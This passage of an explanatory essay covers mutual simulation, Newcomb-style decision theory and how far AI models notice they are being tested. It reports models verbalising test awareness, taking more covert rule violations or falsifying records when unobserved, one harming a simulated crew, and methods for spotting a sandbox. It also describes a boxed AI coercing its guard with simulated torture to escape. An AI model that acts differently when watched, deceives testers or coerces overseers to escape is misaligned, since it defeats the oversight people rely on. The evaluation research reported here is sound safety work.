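- If both play heads exactly half the time, the oracle can answer both questions at random, and its answers produce exactly these probabilities.

The oracle thus leads the players to the ordinary equilibrium. As with mixed-strategy simulation, each learns only the other's probabilities, which don't help here.

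No ordinary computer can run such an oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses strategies that a computer can approximate with a series of guesses. The guesses eventually settle on the right value, but there may be no way to tell when they have. Some of these strategies come to play almost optimally against each other even if the players don't know the game. Almost optimal play is a looser standard than Foster and Young's, under which a player randomises only when its options are exactly equal.

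### Worlds that simulate each other

Wolpert (2024) has since shown, in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, that mutual simulation is possible in another sense. In that paper, one universe simulates another if it contains a computer that can be set up to calculate the other's state at any chosen time. This is possible if the second universe follows rules that a computer could calculate, and the first contains a general-purpose computer with as much memory as it needs. If both universes meet both conditions, each can simulate the other.

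A universe that meets both conditions can simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can be written to use a complete copy of its own code. This doesn't break the rule about step counts, because the simulation falls behind the world it simulates.

Suppose two computers in different worlds each take ten seconds to simulate one second of the other's world. After 1,000 seconds, A has simulated the first 100 seconds of B's world. In those 100 seconds, B has simulated the first 10 seconds of A's world, in which A has simulated one second of B's.

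If both players have to choose at 1,000 seconds, neither knows what the other will do. If B makes its final decision within the first 100 seconds, A can find out in time, but B will have seen only A's first 10 seconds. As Lewis and Richardson argued, only one player can predict the other exactly.

Wolpert's result assumes that a computer could calculate how the universe changes. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, so no computer could simulate the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that such truths limit what people can know, not what a computer can calculate. A computer can run a program step by step even if nobody can prove whether the program will stop. Simulation would be ruled out only if physical processes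 could solve problems that no computer can, and nobody has shown that such processes can exist.

Wolpert considers only what is mathematically possible. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) examines the energy a simulation would need and concludes that it is nearly impossible that we live in one.

### Which kinds of mutual simulation are coherent

Whether mutual simulation makes sense depends on what each player wants to learn and whether their interests conflict:

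| What each player tries to do | If both want to match | In matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Run the other's entire real decision before choosing | Impossible | Impossible |
| Prove what the other will do | Possible for suitable programs | At most one can predict correctly |
| Predict the other's probabilities | Possible | Possible, if both randomise equally |
| Simulate the other's past | Possible | Possible, but it doesn't reveal a simultaneous choice |

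Simulations that stop at random can reveal the other player's real action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as they do when two simulating FairBots meet. In matching pennies, if the other player randomises privately, such simulations can reveal only the probability of each action, not which one the player will take.

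## Whether a simulated agent can tell that it is simulated

In the testing games and in nested simulation, an agent behaves well because it can't tell whether its next action is real. Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections to this assumption in their paper on recursive joint simulation. One is that a simulation can't be indistinguishable from reality, even in principle. The other is that in practice nobody could build one good enough to fool a capable agent.

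### The objection from consciousness

The first objection usually starts from human experience. Someone might argue that they can't be in a simulation because they know they are conscious and a simulated mind wouldn't be. Kovarik and colleagues don't try to settle whether this argument works for people, but they reply that it doesn't work for AI agents, which run on a computer whether or not they are simulated. Such an agent learns about its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle supply the same bits that the real world would.

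The formula action = f(code, inputs, seed) strengthens this reply. Even if the real agent is conscious and its copy isn't, both produce the same output when they run the same program on the same inputs with the same seed, including the same answer to the question "are you conscious?" A difference in consciousness could help the agent only by changing the program's output, and then the computer would no longer be following the program.

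Kovarik and colleagues also argue that even if advanced, conscious AI could always recognise a simulation, simpler programs can't. Developers routinely test such programs, and a programmer could add a rule that takes into account the uncertainty about whether the program is being simulated. They therefore think the useful question is whether, for a given task, there is an agent capable enough to do it but simple enough to be fooled by a simulation.

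The fallback is much weaker, because it shows only that suitable agents exist. A program that reads one number and returns another is easy to fool, but anyone worried about it could usually read its code. People most want to simulate agents that are too complicated to understand from their code.

### How much of the world the agent can see

The second objection is that a capable agent could choose an experiment at random and catch the simulator unprepared. Kovarik and colleagues take this objection more seriously than the first and use two versions of an example to show when it matters.

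In one example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give up to $100,000 to a charity, but each worries that the other will give too little. They authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate for them, and each sends her a program that reads the results of earlier simulations as a list of numbers and returns an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs choose. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that no program could tell whether its choice was real or simulated, as long as Cecile's computer has no security holes.

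In the second version, the agents have to send the money themselves from their owners' online bank accounts. Cecile now needs convincing replicas of the banks' systems, including everything the agents could look up there.

The agents could be equally intelligent in both versions. What changes is how much they can examine. Suppose, for illustration, that each thing an agent looks at has an independent 1% chance of exposing the simulation:

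chance of exposure after n looks = 1 − 0.99^n

| Things the agent looks at | Chance that the simulation is exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 19 | 17% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

In the trust game, Alice could no longer trust Bobble's AI once it had more than a one-in-six chance of recognising the sandbox. Here, the AI needs only 19 looks to pass that threshold.

A simulator can invent each detail of a world when the agent looks for it, rather than building the whole world in advance, but the detail has to fit everything the agent has already seen. An agent that chooses at random where to look makes this harder, because the simulator can't prepare only the likely places.

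The simulator can also answer some of the copy's questions with real information. If the copy asks for today's exchange rate, Cecile can look it up. She can't do the same for actions. If the copy sends $500 to a supplier, she has to invent the supplier's reply or spend real money. She also can't look up facts that don't exist yet. If she runs the simulation on Monday for a decision due on Friday, she has to make up Friday's exchange rate.

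A made-up rate exposes the simulation only if the agent can check it. An agent that knows nothing else about Friday can only judge whether the rate is plausible. But if the real bank signs its statements digitally and the agent can verify the signature, Cecile can't forge a statement for Friday.

Changing the real situation may be easier than building a fake bank. Cecile could keep the agents out of the bank accounts, ask them only for an amount, and make the transfers herself. The real decision would then look just like the simulated one. This works for a donation, but an agent that has to negotiate with suppliers can't do its job without seeing their replies.

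### Honeypots

Virus writers face the same problem when they try to recognise honeypots, which are decoy machines. The virus on a honeypot is the same program that attacks real machines, and only its surroundings are fake.

A virus that avoids too many machines as possible honeypots misses real targets, and defenders can exploit this. Suppose there are 1,000 machines, of which 10 are honeypots. All the honeypots share a feature that the virus can detect, and some of the real machines have it too. The virus writer gains 1 from each successful attack and loses 20 for each honeypot that catches the virus.

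| Share of real machines with the feature | Gain from attacking them | Loss from the 10 honeypots | Best plan for machines with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 200 | Avoid them |
| 50% | 495 | 200 | Attack them |

In the first case, the virus skips 99 real targets and no honeypot catches it. In the second, avoiding the feature would mean skipping half of all real targets, so the virus attacks every machine and all 10 honeypots catch it. The defenders achieve this by making ordinary machines look more like honeypots, without improving the honeypots themselves.

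### How often AI systems mention being tested

When a developer gives a language model an invented task to see what it will do, the developer is the simulator and the model is the copy. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often the reasoning mentions a test. They call these mentions verbalised evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, first saw this happen without prompting in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1% or 2% of cases. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported a much higher figure from part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), this training rewarded the model for solving tasks, before it had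 any safety training. The researchers ran saved versions of the model on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run.

The model hadn't trained on alignment tests, so it hadn't simply learned to recognise familiar examples. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model hadn't started calling everything an alignment test. Hobbhahn reports that in a separate, small training run, the researchers removed examples that mentioned tests, and the rate still went up.

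Later figures have both risen and fallen. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives 14% for GPT-5. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had GPT-6 Astra write that turn, while another AI system simulated the responses of the software tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

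| Model | Type of test | Samples that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests | 1–2% |
| o3 during training | Alignment tests | 2%, rising to 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | Alignment tests | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 (one version) | Alignment tests | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Alignment tests | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with very different rates, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. On other tasks, models rarely mention being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned it less than 5% of the time in every condition.

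A falling rate is also hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI warned against taking the drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as good news. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had a similar problem with o3. In a test where the model could falsify records, the share of samples that discussed grading or oversight fell from 54.9% late in the training run to 2.7% in the released model. Falsification also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading and oversight.

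### What models can tell when someone asks

Another approach is to ask models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, the model answered up to five questions about whether the conversation was a test, and the researchers combined the answers into a score.

They then measured how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect recognition 100%. The models got between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

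Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. It also may not apply to a mid-task agent, which can investigate its surroundings, whereas these models only read finished transcripts.

For its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one with the final turn simulated using Astra, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this more informative than how often Astra mentioned a test. But it measures how realistic the transcript looks to another model afterwards, while the problem for a simulator is what the agent notices as it acts.

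Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did for six models whose internal workings are public. In one family, the models already represented the difference between tests and real use before any training as assistants. Training on example answers strengthened this representation, and later training left it about the same. The models' internal representations didn't reliably match what they wrote.

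### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Testers have to distinguish between an agent recognising a test, mentioning it, and acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. Only acting on it makes the agent behave differently in the simulation than it would in reality.

The best evidence that models act on a suspicion of being tested comes from experiments that change the model's reasoning but not the task. Hobbhahn describes one by Apollo and OpenAI in which the model took more covert actions, meaning hidden rule violations, when researchers removed passages about being tested from its reasoning. It took fewer when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but incomplete, so other things also influenced the model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming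 in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model similarly became more likely to misbehave in some cases.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. GPT-5 samples that mentioned an alignment test contained fewer covert actions overall, but Apollo Research traced this to differences between the tests, some of which produced both more mentions and fewer covert actions.

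Astra's results also suggest that stated awareness isn't the whole explanation for good behaviour. It received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated coding tasks. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. This doesn't rule out awareness that the models didn't state.

These findings can all be true, since mentioning a test may matter in some tasks and not in others. Not knowing when it matters is a problem for testers. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo observed so much stated awareness of being tested in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

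One possible remedy is to change the agent instead of its surroundings. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. However, the adjusted model is no longer an exact copy, so the tester needs some other reason to believe that the adjustment removed only its recognition of the test.

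### Mistaking reality for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Models often do this when asked whether a situation is a test. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, six models classified real coding sessions. On average, they answered "test" 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the AI's side of the conversation, and 60% when a Gemini model had. Asking the models about tests may itself have made them more likely to suspect one.

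Without prompting, models mistake real use for a test much less often. In the original conversations behind OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the models' reasoning suggested a test 0.76% of the time. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found models reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, after confirming each case by hand.

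If tests are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a model's suspicions wrong. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 9.6% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks, and one task in 1,000 is a test. In a million tasks, it will correctly suspect a test 96 times and wrongly suspect one about 7,600 times, so about 99% of its suspicions will be wrong.

Some mistakes come from the model's false beliefs about the world. Hobbhahn says that models are sometimes confused about the date, so a test that gives the correct date may look fake to them. One of OpenAI's o4-mini models refused to believe that its successor could be called o4 or o5, and the testers had to rewrite the scenario. Making a simulation more accurate can therefore make it less convincing, and a model can doubt a real situation for the same reason.

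How an agent behaves when it mistakes a real situation for a test depends on why it cares about tests. If it wants to pass so that it can misbehave later, it will behave well, which helps the tester. But if it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters, it may become careless. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put AI agents in charge of life support on a simulated moon base. Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation in 75% of runs, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6, but still harmed the simulated crew. The experiment doesn't show whether that belief caused the harm. If it did, an agent that held the same belief on a real base would endanger real people.

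## How an agent that may be simulated should choose

An agent that can't rule out being a copy has to compare what its choice would achieve if it is real with what that choice would achieve if it is a copy. The best choice depends on how likely each case is and on what a copy cares about. Newcomb's problem is the simplest example.

### Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates

The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the player to take it alone.

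Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the player should take both. Nozick pointed out that a friend who could see into the boxes would certainly advise this. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability a, the average payoffs are:

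one box: 1,000,000a

both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a)

One box is better whenever a is above 50.05%. In a 2020 survey, 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

Suppose the predictor runs a faithful copy of the player in front of two simulated boxes, then fills the real closed box according to what the copy takes. The player knows this but can't tell whether it is the real player or the copy. If it is the copy, it chooses before the predictor fills the real box, so its choice affects how much money goes in.

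Let q be the player's probability of being the copy. Suppose also that the player wants the real player to get as much as possible, whichever of the two it is:

expected gain from taking one box = q × 1,000,000

expected loss from taking one box = (1 − q) × 1,000

A causal reasoner therefore takes one box when q is above 1/1001:

| Probability of being the copy (q) | Expected gain from taking one box | Expected loss | Causal choice |
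|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $500 | $999.50 | Both boxes |
| 1% | $10,000 | $990 | One box |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500 | One box |

The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes this argument with q at 50%. Its author, a mathematics student, hadn't found the idea elsewhere. In the discussion, Radford Neal pointed to his 2006 paper, which makes the same argument, and to earlier blog posts by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a writer called Count Iblis.

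The copy chooses, the predictor fills the box, and then the real player chooses, so no choice affects an earlier event. This answers one reader's objection that a causal theory can't let a choice affect an earlier prediction. The player doesn't know whether they are the copy or the real player, but this doesn't cause trouble for causal reasoning. A defender of the argument compared the player to someone who knows that they descend from a famous person but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

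A more serious limit is that the argument covers only predictors that simulate. The post claims that a reliable predictor almost certainly must simulate, because a player could base the choice on any mental process that the predictor failed to reproduce. This is plausible for a player trying to be unpredictable. But a predictor could also prove what a simple program will do without running it, or guess correctly from a person's known habits. In those cases, q is zero and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes.

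The same uncertainty can help an evidential reasoner. In the transparent version of the problem, both boxes are open, and the predictor fills the large one only if the player would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million already knows it is there and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers whether such a reasoner could avoid this outcome by committing in advance, and finds that uncertainty about being the simulated copy is a clearer solution. This solution works only if the simulation shows the copy a full box, because otherwise a player who sees the million knows they are not the copy.

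### What the copy has to care about

The argument for taking one box fails if each player cares only about its own money. The copy then wants the simulated money, and since the contents of the simulated boxes are already fixed, it takes both, as does the real player. The predictor therefore leaves the real closed box empty, however high q is.

According to the forum post, this may be where the theory fails, but anyone designing an agent would want its copies to serve the real one. A person who plans to give the money to charity also has no problem, because the copy and the original want the same real charity to benefit.

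Taking one box can be the better choice even if a copy cares only a little about the real player. Suppose a copy values its own simulated dollars fully and the real player's dollars at a fraction w of that. Taking one box costs the player $1,000 of its own money whether it is the copy or the real player, and the expected benefit is q × w × $1,000,000, where q is the probability that it is the copy. At q = 50%, taking one box is better if w is above 0.2%.

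### Dr. Evil

Threats against copies reverse this condition, because they work only on an agent that cares what happens to it in the simulation. The best-known example is in Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base, and that Dup is reading the same message. It will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

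Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, based on a principle of indifference. Under this principle, people who know that several individuals in their world are in a state they can't distinguish from their own should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Dr. Evil's memories of a long criminal career don't help him tell which one he is, since Dup has the same memories. The principle applies only to individuals in the same possible world, so it doesn't imply that everyone should give a 50% chance to being a brain in a vat.

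Elga supports the principle with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. If it lands heads, they let only Al wake up. If it lands tails, they let only the duplicate wake up. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, since he knew beforehand that someone would wake in exactly this state. If b is the probability he gave to being Al before taking the coin into account, then:

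chance of heads after waking = 0.1b / (0.1b + 0.9(1 − b))

This equals 10% only if b is one half, so Al must have considered himself equally likely to be either person.

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) examines the indifference principle using Bayesian probability. Its formula shows where a critic can object. If Al starts out 90% sure that he is Al, waking up raises his probability of heads to 50%, so someone who rejects indifference will also reject Elga's 10%.

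Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. People know the odds of a fair coin, but Dr. Evil may have no basis for assigning any probability, including 50%. Weatherson also argues that these principles tend to give incoherent results in some paradoxical cases.

Elga is uneasy about the conclusion because it would make the Earth's fate depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences, each facing torture if it *does* surrender. With 300 of them, he would be more than 99% sure that he was one, so he shouldn't surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that face torture if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil could then make millions.

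### Threatening a rogue AI, and being threatened by one

Rolf Nelson proposed using such a threat to deter a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped human control. People would commit in advance that, if they ever control a powerful AI, they will use it to simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead. The simulators would let a simulated AI continue pursuing its goal if it spared humanity and shut it down if it didn't. A real rogue AI, unsure whether it was simulated, would then have a reason to spare humanity.

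The demand can be small. Suppose sparing humanity costs a real rogue AI a fraction k of what it could achieve, and defiance costs a simulated one everything. The AI should comply if:

q > k/(1 + k)

If it can spare humanity for a billionth of its resources, a one-in-a-billion chance of being simulated is roughly enough.

Stuart Armstrong reversed the threat in *The AI in a box boxes you*, which the forum page *AI boxing (containment)* dates to February 2010. An AI locked inside a computer tells its guard, Dave, that it will create several million conscious copies of him, give them his experiences of the last five minutes, and torture any that refuse to release it. Then it asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. If there are a million copies and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, his chance of being the real guard is about one in a million.

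Some readers replied that only the real Dave's decision counts, because a copy can't release anything, and that the AI can't torture the real Dave. They are right that only the real Dave can let the AI out, but this doesn't help if Dave fears torture, since he may be a copy and the AI would punish a copy for what it chose.

### Three things the threats need

The following payoffs show how these threats work. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being simulated:

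| | If real | If simulated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Defy | 50 | −100 | −25 |

The agent should comply whenever its chance of being simulated is above 6/17, or about 35%, so that chance doesn't have to be exactly the 50% that Elga defends.

The agent complies only if it cares enough about what happens to it in the simulation. If it gives simulated payoffs a weight of w, complying is worth −5 + 5w and defying is worth 25 − 50w, so w must be above 6/11, or about 55%, for it to comply. An agent that cares only about reality values complying at −5 and defying at 25, so it defies. Kovarik and colleagues think an AI's designer would naturally want the AI to care only about reality.

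Defenders of these threats can reply that the distinction is meaningless for some goals. A rogue AI that wants to finish a long calculation succeeds even if the computer that finishes it is simulated. But an AI that wants to make real paperclips gets none from a simulation, so deterrence may work only on AIs with unusual goals. People are vulnerable for a different reason, because most care about their own pain, and the copy's pain would be theirs if they turned out to be the copy.

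The simulator must also be willing to spend resources on the simulation and carry out the threat. Elga removes any doubt about this by making the Force perfectly honest. In the example, if the simulator delivers the simulated rewards and punishments only with probability t, the agent complies only when w × t is above 6/11, or about 55%. If w and t are both 70%, their product is 49%, and the agent defies.

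By the time Nelson's humans can simulate rogue AIs, they have already survived, so the simulations gain them nothing in their own world. They would also have to simulate a great many AIs that never existed. The reply is that people who wouldn't run the simulations after surviving couldn't have deterred the AI that threatened them, so Nelson's humans should want to be people who keep the commitment.

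Dave can doubt whether Armstrong's AI is able to simulate him, as well as whether it is honest. The AI can learn very little about his brain from a text conversation, and a computer small enough to lock away may not be able to run even one copy of him. A defender could say that the copies needn't resemble Dave, provided they believe they are ordinary guards in an ordinary world, but then the threat would work only if Dave believed that his own life might be such an invention. If he switches the AI off, it can't torture anyone afterwards, though it might threaten to do so if it ever escapes another way.

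Finally, the agent must not have a policy of ignoring threats. An AI that can simulate Dave accurately will see that he responds to threats by switching it off, so it gains nothing by threatening him. The same reasoning protects the trading program from the researcher with a virus.

Adopting the policy can turn out worse than complying. If the agent in the example defies a simulator that goes ahead anyway, the real agent gets 50 and the copy gets −100, for a total of −50. If the policy deters the simulator, there is no copy and the total is 50. Compliance gives a total of 0. An agent that counts both lives equally should therefore adopt the policy if it deters the simulator more than half the time.

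A simulator could try to defeat the policy by committing first to carry out the threat whatever happens, which leads back to the commitment race. The agent also has to distinguish threats from offers. If an AI tortures copies only to put pressure on Dave, giving in rewards it for starting. If it would have tortured them anyway and offers to stop in exchange for something, a deal could benefit both sides. Dave may not be able to tell which case he faces.

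The policy that protects Dave from the boxed AI could also protect a rogue AI from Nelson's threat. The AI could alter itself to ignore such threats before it learned anything about the outside world, and people who later simulated it would find that it had already committed. They could resolve to punish it anyway, hoping that an AI that foresaw this wouldn't bother to alter itself.

### How likely an agent should think it is the copy

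With one original and one copy, 50% is the natural value for q. The rules for self-locating belief give different answers when the number of copies is uncertain. Philosophers usually compare them using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is?

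Thirders answer 1/3, because there are three possible wakings and only one follows heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way and has learned nothing about the coin. Halfers disagree about what she should think if she is told this is the first waking. Single halfers raise the probability of heads to 2/3, while double halfers keep it at 1/2, and thirders raise theirs from 1/3 to 1/2.

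The absent-minded driver, a puzzle from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, shows how such beliefs affect decisions. A driver will come to two exits that look identical, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p whenever he reaches an exit, his average payoff is:

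4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best plan is to continue two thirds of the time, for an average of 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit and reconsiders. On average, he reaches the first exit once per trip and the second two thirds of a time, so a thirder thinks there is a 60% chance that this is the first. If it is, and he continues, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from following his plan at the next one. Therefore:

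continuing now: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

leaving now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

A thirder has no reason to change his plan. A halfer reasons that a third of trips end at the first exit, and that on the rest he is equally likely to be at either exit. This gives a 2/3 chance that he is at the first, which makes continuing worth 1.67 and leaving 1.33, so he wants to continue more often than he planned.

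### Choosing an act or a policy

Both drivers were choosing a single act, treating what they do at the other exit as fixed. A driver could instead choose a policy, knowing that whatever he decides here he will also decide there. This changes which rule for beliefs works best. The game's payoffs imply that the four kinds of driver settle on these probabilities:

| Rule for beliefs | What the driver chooses | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
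|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | An act | 67% | 1.33 |
| Halfer | An act | 74% | 1.32 |
| Thirder | A policy | 53% | 1.28 |
| Halfer | A policy | 67% | 1.33 |

The thirder who chooses a policy does worst because he double-counts trips with two decisions. He gives those trips extra weight and also assumes that his choice controls both decisions. The halfer who chooses an act makes neither adjustment.

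The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor only sometimes simulates the player. Suppose it simulates with probability s and otherwise fills the closed box without considering the player. A policy of taking one box costs a certain $1,000 and gains an average of s × $1,000,000, so it pays when s is above 0.1%. An agent that chooses an act decides by q, which is s/(1 + s) for a thirder and s/2 for a halfer. The thirder takes one box when s is above 0.1%, which matches the best policy, but the halfer does so only when s is above about 0.2%. At s = 0.15%, the halfer takes both boxes and gives up an average of $500.

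An agent that chooses a policy from the start doesn't need to decide how likely it is to be the copy. If the predictor always simulates, the agent compares a policy that earns $1,000,000 with one that earns $1,000. The agent still has to decide whose payoffs count, so choosing a policy doesn't settle whether Dr. Evil should care about his duplicate, Dup.

### When the rules agree

The rules for beliefs give different answers for the driver because he can face the same decision twice in one trip without noticing, which game theorists call absentmindedness. If an agent can face a given decision only once, thirders and double halfers agree.

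One such case is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it gives the player $1,000,000 if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. A player who hears the request seems to have lost the toss already, so paying looks pointless. But *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* supposes that the predictor simulates the player only on heads. Exactly one player then hears the request on either result, the copy on heads and the real player on tails, so both rules give a 50% chance of being the copy. If the player cares about the real payoff, paying is worth:

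0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950

This is also the value of a policy of paying, calculated before the toss.

Kovarik and colleagues reach a similar result for recursive joint simulation, where agents watch nested simulations of their own game before they act. An agent may not know how many simulations lie above it, but it has seen how many lie below. Only one round in each run has exactly that number below it, so no agent faces the same decision twice. If each further simulation runs with probability p, thirders and double halfers both conclude:

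chance of being n levels below reality = pⁿ(1 − p)

This is also the chance that exactly n more rounds will follow in the matching repeated game, so the equivalence with repeated play holds from the agent's point of view too.

Single halfers disagree, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that the single-halfer rule gives odd answers even without simulation or forgetting. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two. A player in the first round should presumably assign a probability of 1/2 to there being a second round. A single halfer assigns only 1/3, because the first round is all of a short game but only half of a long one.

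Thirders and halfers agree on whether to cooperate, which the agents decide after watching the simulations. If the agents also had to consent before each simulation ran, they could face that decision many times without being able to tell the occasions apart, and thirders and halfers could disagree again.
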